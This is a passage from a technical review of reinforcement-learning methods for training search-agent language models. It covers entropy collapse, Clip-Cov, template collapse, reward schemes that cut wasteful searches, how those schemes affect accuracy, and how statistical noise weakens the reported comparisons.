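Verma concludes that no constant bonus can work, because the pressure towards low entropy changes during training. Two failed versions are weak evidence for such a general claim. Both RAGEN papers use an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.001, and some of their runs remain stable.

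Clip-Higher raises only the upper limit of the clip, from 1.2 to 1.28 in Verma's fifth version. This matters mainly for unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 under either limit, but one with a probability of 0.01 in a correct rollout stops being pushed up at 0.012 under the old limit and at 0.0128 under the new one. The change lets the probability of rare but useful choices rise slightly further, but it doesn't stop training from making common choices more common. The fourth version therefore looked stable for a while before its entropy fell.

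#### How Clip-Cov selects tokens

Clip-Cov excludes a few tokens from each update, namely those that do most to narrow the policy's choices. Verma gives the rule as

$$\operatorname{cov}_i=(p_i-\bar p)(A_i-\bar A),$$

where $p_i$ is the token's probability, $A_i$ its advantage, and the bars mark averages over the batch. The software picks tokens with high values and blocks their gradients, so they don't affect the network in that update. Verma's fifth version did this for a fraction of 0.0002, or 20 tokens in an update of 100,000, with a lower bound of 1.0 and an upper bound of 5.0 on the covariance.

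The product is high for likely tokens in good rollouts and for unlikely tokens in bad ones. Making the first kind more likely or the second kind less likely concentrates the policy's probability on tokens that were already likely. Verma describes only the first kind as the target, but his settings seem to favour the second.

In a batch with an average probability of 0.8 and an average advantage of zero, a token with a probability of 0.99 and an advantage of +1.22 has a covariance of 0.23. A token with a probability of 0.05 and an advantage of −0.82 has a covariance of 0.62. Neither reaches Clip-Cov's lower bound of 1.0, which suggests that the software uses the logarithm of the probability. If the average logarithm is −0.7, the covariances are 0.84 and 1.88, so only the unlikely token in the wrong rollout reaches the bound. Such tokens also cause the exploding updates described in the previous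 section, so Clip-Cov may stabilise training partly by blocking those updates.

#### How strong the evidence is

The fifth version scored best of the five in both of Verma's larger evaluations, although its average accuracy differed between them. He also reports that accuracy rose by 8.4 points on NQ and 5.6 on TriviaQA between steps 500 and 750, while entropy slowly fell. But these figures come from about 36 questions per set, so the gains are three more correct answers on NQ and two on TriviaQA. On 500 questions per set, the scores at step 750 were about 7 and 11 points lower than on the small sets.

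One of Verma's comparisons also weakens the case for Clip-Cov, although the method may have helped the fifth version. A run without Clip-Cov kept its entropy up too, but its accuracy rose and fell without a clear trend. Another run used Clip-Cov and changed the number of turns during training. It did well early on but later collapsed into very short responses.

Clip-Cov's effect on wasteful searching is even less clear. It leaves the reward unchanged, and the fifth version also had the correctness gate and Verma's penalties for searches and near-duplicate queries. If the agent avoided spamming searches, those reward terms are the more obvious explanation.

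### Healthy entropy, useless reasoning

Researchers also use entropy as a warning sign. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' runs, entropy often became erratic before the reward fell. The spread of rewards between rollouts also gave early warning. In one FrozenLake run with PPO, that spread dropped sharply at step 40, but the average reward didn't collapse until step 90. Removing the half of the prompts with the least varied rewards prevented the collapse.

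A rise in the number of searches can also be an early sign of collapse. In four later runs that normalised each part of the reward separately, Verma saw the number of turns per question jump about 15 steps before the reward fell. He suggests saving a checkpoint and intervening once turns exceed 1.5 times their usual level. This wouldn't work for every collapse, since the number of valid searches hardly changed before the collapse that Deng and colleagues studied.

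Stable entropy can be misleading as well. *RAGEN-2* describes *template collapse*, in which a policy varies its wording but writes much the same reasoning whatever the question. Let $X$ be the question and $Z$ the reasoning. The total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X).$$

Ordinary entropy metrics track $H(Z\mid X)$, the variety among attempts at the same question. The *mutual information*, $I(X;Z)$, is the part of the total variety that depends on the question.

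Suppose a policy faces two equally likely questions and can open its reasoning in four ways. If it uses the first two openings equally often for one question and the last two equally often for the other, the entropy for each question and the mutual information between question and opening are both $\ln 2=0.69$. If it uses the first two openings equally often for both questions, the mutual information is zero but the entropy for each question is still 0.69, so a chart of that entropy would look the same in both cases.

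Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate mutual information during training by computing the probability of a piece of reasoning under every question in the batch. The simplest version counts how often the question that prompted the reasoning gives it the highest probability. With eight questions, this would happen 12.5% of the time by chance. The method needs no other model or new rollouts.

Across runs with different KL penalties, entropy bonuses and filters, the best version of the mutual information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with the success rate, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. Changing the KL penalty or the entropy bonus mostly changed entropy and had little effect on mutual information. Pushing entropy too high made performance collapse. The correlation of 0.39 is moderate, and part of it may come from the filters, which tended to raise both mutual information and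 success.

The filter that worked best keeps the prompts whose rewards vary most between rollouts. Across four puzzle and maths tasks, it raised the average success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 67.6% to 74.5% with PPO. With GRPO, the average rose from 67.5% to 71.2%, although the result on FrozenLake fell by three points. The table shows some of the filters tested on Sokoban, with mutual information given as the share of correct matches.

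| Filter | Best success rate | Mutual information measure | Entropy | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 0.54 | 2.76 | Yes |
| Reward variation, main rule | 38% | 0.84 | 1.64 | No |
| Reward variation, a different cut-off | 45% | 0.36 | 3.01 | No |
| Response length | 16% | 0.91 | 1.65 | Yes |

The first two rows fit the paper's argument, since success rose with mutual information while entropy fell. The last two don't, because the run with the highest success rate had the lowest mutual information, and the run with the highest mutual information collapsed. Mutual information is useful to include in a training chart, but a single value is weak evidence of whether a run is healthy.

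*RAGEN-2* attributes template collapse to the KL and entropy terms, which it says exert a constant pull regardless of the input. This explanation fits the entropy bonus better than the KL penalty, because the reference model's reasoning depends on the question. A policy pulled back towards that model should keep some of this dependence.

For search agents, the measure could reveal reasoning that has become formulaic, such as the same sentence about needing more information before every query. It would be much less useful against search spamming. Reasoning that introduces five rewordings of "Sydney Opera House architect" is specific to that question, so its mutual information with the question can stay high even if four of the five searches are useless.

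## Whether the fixes cost accuracy

A fix for wasteful searching or collapse is worth having only if the agent still answers about as well as before. The table compares training without each fix (left of the arrow) and with it (right). A dash means the figure isn't available for that result. The last row comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), in which Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues trained every version with three random seeds, which set the order of the questions and the random draws in the rollouts.

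| Fix | Model | Searches per question | Accuracy | Seeds | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTC with PPO | 7B | 3.68 → 1.47 | 0.383 → 0.398 | – | Own run of Search-R1 |
| IKEA | 3B | 1.86 → 1.07 | 0.486 → 0.484 | – | Same training, no search term |
| SAAS | 7B | 1.25 → 0.97 | 0.429 → 0.487 | – | Search-R1 |
| Penalty for any call (image questions) | 7B | 99.8% → 81.9% of questions | 0.526 → 0.477 | – | Answer and format reward |
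| Reward for matching the label (image questions) | 7B | 99.8% → 88.8% of questions | 0.526 → 0.528 | – | Answer and format reward |
| HiPRAG with GRPO | 7B | – | 0.612 → 0.672 | – | Same training, no bonus |
| DeSA | 3B | – | 0.336 → 0.363 | – | Exact-match reward |
| F1+ | 7B | – | 0.391 → 0.429 | – | Plain F1 reward |
| SAPO | 3B | – | 0.388 → 0.429 | – | Own run of GRPO |
| LLDS | 7B | – | 0.350 → 0.480 | – | Published GRPO score |
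| F1 instead of exact match | 0.8B | 6.2 → 3.4 (one seed) | 0.271 → 0.305 | 3 | Own runs with exact match |

Accuracy is comparable only within a row, because the measures differ between rows. Most rows use exact match (EM), but *SAAS* used a language-model judge and HiPRAG counted any answer that contained the reference answer as correct.

The penalty for any call lowered accuracy by about five points. The more selective methods cut searches with almost no loss of average accuracy, although the 3-billion-parameter version of OTC lost 1.8 points. *CRISP* (2026) is also selective. A trained recogniser sorts an agent's steps into critical and redundant ones, and the efficiency reward based on this sorting counts only if the answer is right.

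Average accuracy can stay the same while accuracy on some questions falls. IKEA lost about five points on multi-hop questions that the untrained model couldn't answer from memory. The 3-billion-parameter *SAAS* model beat Search-R1 on six of the seven question sets but not on NQ, where it made 0.72 searches per question and scored 43.6%. Search-R1 made 1.20 and scored 45.0%, and HiPRAG made 1.39 and scored 52.5%.

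### Gains that depend on the baseline

LLDS has the largest gain in the table, but also the weakest baseline. Deng and colleagues report a 37% improvement on the 7-billion-parameter base model, from 0.350 to 0.480. They took the 0.350 from the Search-R1 paper and argue that using it favours GRPO, because it comes from the best checkpoint before the collapse. But their own table gives 0.431 for PPO, and other researchers got much better results from GRPO.

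| Comparison, 7B model | Average EM | Gain from LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Search-R1 paper | 0.350 | 37% |
| GRPO, Jin, Yoon and colleagues | 0.420 | 14% |
| PPO, Search-R1 paper | 0.431 | 11% |
| GRPO with a prompt that asks for no explicit reasoning, Xu and colleagues | 0.433 | 11% |
| Tree-GRPO | 0.439 | 9% |
| REINFORCE with F1+, Xu and colleagues | 0.442 | 9% |

LLDS still scores higher every time, and the evidence that it prevents collapse doesn't depend on this choice. But about 10% is a more realistic estimate of the gain than 37%. For the 3-billion-parameter base model, Deng and colleagues report a gain of 45.2%. The GRPO score printed beside it is 0.312, which would make the gain 41%. The 45.2% figure matches a baseline of 0.303, the score of both the PPO version and a GRPO version trained on NQ alone.

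The apparent benefit of the F1+ reward, which subtracts a little for a missing search or answer, also depends on the baseline. Xu and colleagues raised average EM from 0.403, in their run of Search-R1, to 0.442. The new prompt accounts for 1.9 points of the gain and the switch from PPO to REINFORCE for another 1.5. Adding F1+ then contributed only 0.5 points, and 0.3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model.

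Search counts vary between baselines too. OTC averaged 1.47 searches per question, far fewer than its own Search-R1 baseline, but *SAAS* measured only 1.25 for a Search-R1 agent of the same size.

Verma's 4-billion-parameter agent, trained with the correctness gate, averaged 28.2% over six question sets, compared with a published 33.9% for the 3-billion-parameter Search-R1. But Verma also trained only a small add-on to the model and used batches about an eighth the size of Search-R1's, so the lower score doesn't show that the gate reduces accuracy.

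### Four rewards in one setup

Zhao and colleagues avoid most of these problems by training all their agents in the same code. They used 9,000 multi-hop questions, allowed up to four searches, and tested on 4,125 questions from five sets, with four attempts at each. They compared four ways of assigning credit under GRPO:

- The Search-R1 reward scores only the final answer.
- GiGPO also compares steps that different rollouts took from similar states.
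- IGPO rewards each search for making the reference answer more probable.
- Tree-GRPO starts several continuations from the same point in a rollout and compares their results.

The table gives average EM, followed by searches per question. Hermes is the format for tool calls that the two instruction-tuned models already knew.

| Model and call format | Answer only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
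| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 0.495, 1.7 | 0.472, 1.6 | 0.491, 3.0 | 0.446, 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 0.452, 2.1 | 0.446, 1.6 | 0.338, 2.7 | 0.418, 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 tags | 0.424, 2.1 | 0.454, 1.6 | 0.429, 1.9 | 0.449, 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 tags | 0.396, 2.1 | 0.412, 1.7 | 0.381, 2.0 | 0.413, 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, Search-R1 tags | 0.455, 2.0 | 0.435, 1.6 | 0.297, 1.0 | 0.405, 1.7 |

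The answer-only reward gave the highest accuracy in three of the five settings. Agents trained with GiGPO made about 19% fewer searches on average, and their accuracy, averaged over the five settings, was practically the same. This is fairly good evidence that an agent can search less without answering worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute the reduction to discounting, which gives more credit to steps near the end of a rollout and so favours short rollouts.

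With Qwen3-8B in the Hermes format, IGPO did nearly as well as the answer-only reward, but it made 3.0 searches instead of 1.7. In a separate test on 2,000 questions, about 40% of the documents it retrieved had appeared in earlier steps, compared with 4% for the answer-only agent. When most answers are wrong, the reward for individual searches dominates the update, so IGPO keeps encouraging searches. With the base model, it settled on one search and scored 0.297, perhaps because a weaker model's probabilities don't reliably show whether a search helped.

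The same test compared each trained agent's queries with those the untrained model would have written at the same point. The answer-only agent's queries retrieved 37.2% of the relevant documents, compared with 41.7% for the untrained model's. Only the GiGPO agent's queries retrieved more than the untrained model's, with 49.6% against 40.0%. This fits Chandradevan and colleagues' finding that better query writing explains little of what agents gain from training.

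#### The corpus, the turn limit and the batch size

Adding the missing documents to the training corpus mattered more than the choice among these rewards. When both searched the completed corpus, the answer-only agent trained on it scored 0.495, compared with 0.437 for the agent trained on the old corpus. Training on the completed corpus also cut the answer-only agent's searches from 2.2 to 1.7. The other three methods became more accurate too, but they searched more.

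The old corpus also hid differences between methods. When Zhao and colleagues used it for both training and testing, the four average scores differed by at most 1.1 points, compared with 4.9 points on the completed corpus. Most of the studies in the first table used the old corpus.

Limiting searches during training did not reduce accuracy, but imposing a limit after training reduced it sharply. The answer-only agent trained with up to 4 searches scored 0.495 even when allowed 32 in testing. The agent trained with up to 32 scored 0.433 and averaged 5.4 searches, according to the detailed results (the paper's summary gives about 8). When this agent was allowed only 4 searches in testing, its score fell to 0.221. An operator who limits a trained agent's searches to save money could therefore lose about half of its correct answers.

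More varied training data mainly made training more stable. After about 700 training steps, the answer-only agent scored 0.463 with five passes through 9,000 questions and 0.433 with one pass through 45,000. With the two smaller training sets, at least one of the four methods collapsed in the second half of training.

Averaging over four attempts per question reduces the effect of chance in testing but not in training, and a small change to the training could reverse the ranking of the methods. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Search-R1 tags, Tree-GRPO ranked first and the answer-only reward third at a batch size of 32. At a batch size of 64, the answer-only reward ranked first, at 0.449, and Tree-GRPO ranked last, at 0.383. A gap of two or three points in the table is therefore weak evidence that one reward is better than another.

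### Three rewards on a very small model

Jayadas and colleagues at Leiden University trained Qwen3.5-0.8B with GRPO on MuSiQue, changing only the reward and the seed between runs. They tested it on 51,713 questions from the seven standard sets. The rewards were exact match (EM), token F1, and the ReSearch version of F1, which gives 0.1 to a well-formed answer with no correct word. The table shows the best average EM each run reached within 180 steps. The untrained model scored 0.092.

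| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with the 0.1 minimum | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |

The exact-match (EM) reward came last at all three seeds, even though it trains for EM. If the reward made no difference, the chance that a reward chosen in advance would come last all three times is $(1/3)^3$, or 3.7%. The chance that any one of the three rewards would do so is 11%, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

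Exact match may do worse partly because the model learns more slowly with it. The exact-match run with seed 44 continued to step 310, where it reached 0.318 and overtook F1 with the 0.1 minimum. When the runs are compared at their full lengths, exact match comes last at only two of the three seeds.

Jayadas and colleagues suspect that exact match gives a small model too little to learn from. Early in training, just under 5% of its answers were exact matches. If every rollout had a 5% chance of success, all five in a group would fail 77% of the time ($0.95^5=0.77$), and the model would learn nothing from that group under GRPO. F1 can still give a partly correct answer a higher score than a completely wrong one. The researchers didn't record how much rewards varied within groups, but updates were smallest under exact match at every seed, as we would expect if their explanation is right.

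The F1 rewards also led to fewer searches, although they don't directly penalize searching. At seed 44, searches per question fell from 6.6 to 3.4 under F1 but only from 6.5 to 6.2 under exact match. In the same runs, the share of rollouts without a valid answer fell from 72% to 1% under F1 but only to 37% under exact match. Nearly all the rollouts without a valid answer had hit the 8,192-token limit. A shorter rollout is more likely to reach an answer, and under F1 even a partly correct answer earns some reward, so the limit probably works as an indirect penalty on long searches.

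Missing answers also explain most of the accuracy gap on multi-hop questions. The exact-match agents failed to finish 22.8% of these rollouts, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the minimum. Among finished rollouts with two searches, the exact-match agents were right slightly more often than the others. In seven of the nine runs, the checkpoints that searched more tended to score higher, so searching less didn't itself make the agents more accurate.

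#### Why larger models gave the opposite result

Xu and colleagues found that training 3- and 7-billion-parameter models with F1 made them answer less often and less accurately than training with exact match did. Model size alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because, as Jayadas and colleagues point out, R1-Searcher also compared the two rewards on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that F1 did better. The 0.1 minimum doesn't explain it either, because plain F1 caused no lasting answer avoidance in the Leiden runs. Jayadas and colleagues leave open what triggers the avoidance.

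Model size could still affect how much partial credit helps. If a larger model answers 45% of the questions correctly, the five rollouts in a group are all wrong or all right only about 7% of the time, so exact match usually provides a signal. A larger model may also have less to learn about finishing. The small model initially gave no valid answer in 72% of its rollouts, and F1 gave it more chances to learn that giving an answer can earn reward.

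Xu and colleagues also trained differently, using PPO instead of GRPO and NQ and HotpotQA instead of MuSiQue. They describe the first 250 steps of their F1 run as stable. In the Leiden study, only the runs with seed 44 continued past step 250, so the others may have ended before answer avoidance could develop. One F1 run had a deep drop in test accuracy between steps 130 and 190 but later recovered.

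### How much of a difference is noise

Small tests can't show whether a fix costs a few points. If an agent answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At an accuracy of 50%, the margin is 16.3 points for 36 questions, 8.8 for the 125 questions of Bamboogle, 4.4 for 500 and 3.1 for 1,000. Comparing two agents on the same questions helps, because only the questions on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose two agents disagree on 100 of 500 questions, with one right on 55 of these and the other on 45. The difference is 2 points, with a margin of 3.9, so the agent with the higher score may be the worse one.

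Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score makes the error worse, because that checkpoint is often the luckiest one. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors on a 36-question test were independent, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average. Checkpoints from one run share some of their errors, so the real effect is smaller. This effect probably explains part of the drop in Verma's best scores when he moved from about 36 questions per set to 500.

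Larger tests can still give inconsistent results. Verma evaluated the same agent twice with 500 questions per set, and the scores differed by nearly eight points, more than sampling error can explain. He suspects that the test files, tool description, answer extraction, checkpoint or retriever differed.

Jayadas and colleagues had far more test questions, but they chose each checkpoint on the same questions they used for the final score. Choosing among 18 to 31 checkpoints per run this way probably raised all the scores, and may have raised some more than others. They consider only the largest of the three gaps between F1 and exact match (1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points) clearly bigger than this effect.

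With the same reward, accuracy also differed by 3.0 to 5.2 points between the best and worst of their three seeds. Larger models may vary less, but several differences in the first table are much smaller than that, including those for OTC, IKEA and the label-matching reward. These results make a large loss of accuracy unlikely, but they can't rule out a loss of two or three points.

Few of these studies repeat their training runs. Yang and colleagues trained once per condition when they tested a judge for needless tool calls, and Verma trained once for each change to his reward. Deng and colleagues, Xu and colleagues and *SAAS* report a single score for each setting, with no range across seeds.

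### What happens in larger models

Jayadas and colleagues note that almost all published results on this kind of training come from earlier-generation models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the agents in the first table use Qwen2.5, released in 2024. Newer and larger models such as o4-mini and Kimi K2 also search too much, but tests of finished models don't show how a search penalty during training would affect them.

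Ye and colleagues used CARE-PO to train three models, including the largest in the penalty studies, which has 27 billion parameters. Only the middle-sized model lost accuracy on multi-hop questions, so their results show no clear trend with size.

OTC and IKEA weakly suggest that search penalties cause fewer problems in larger models. At 3 billion parameters, OTC with PPO slightly reduced accuracy, and models trained with IKEA searched about once whatever the question. Neither problem appeared at 7 billion parameters. This may be because larger models store more facts and can skip more searches without losing accuracy, but the differences are small.
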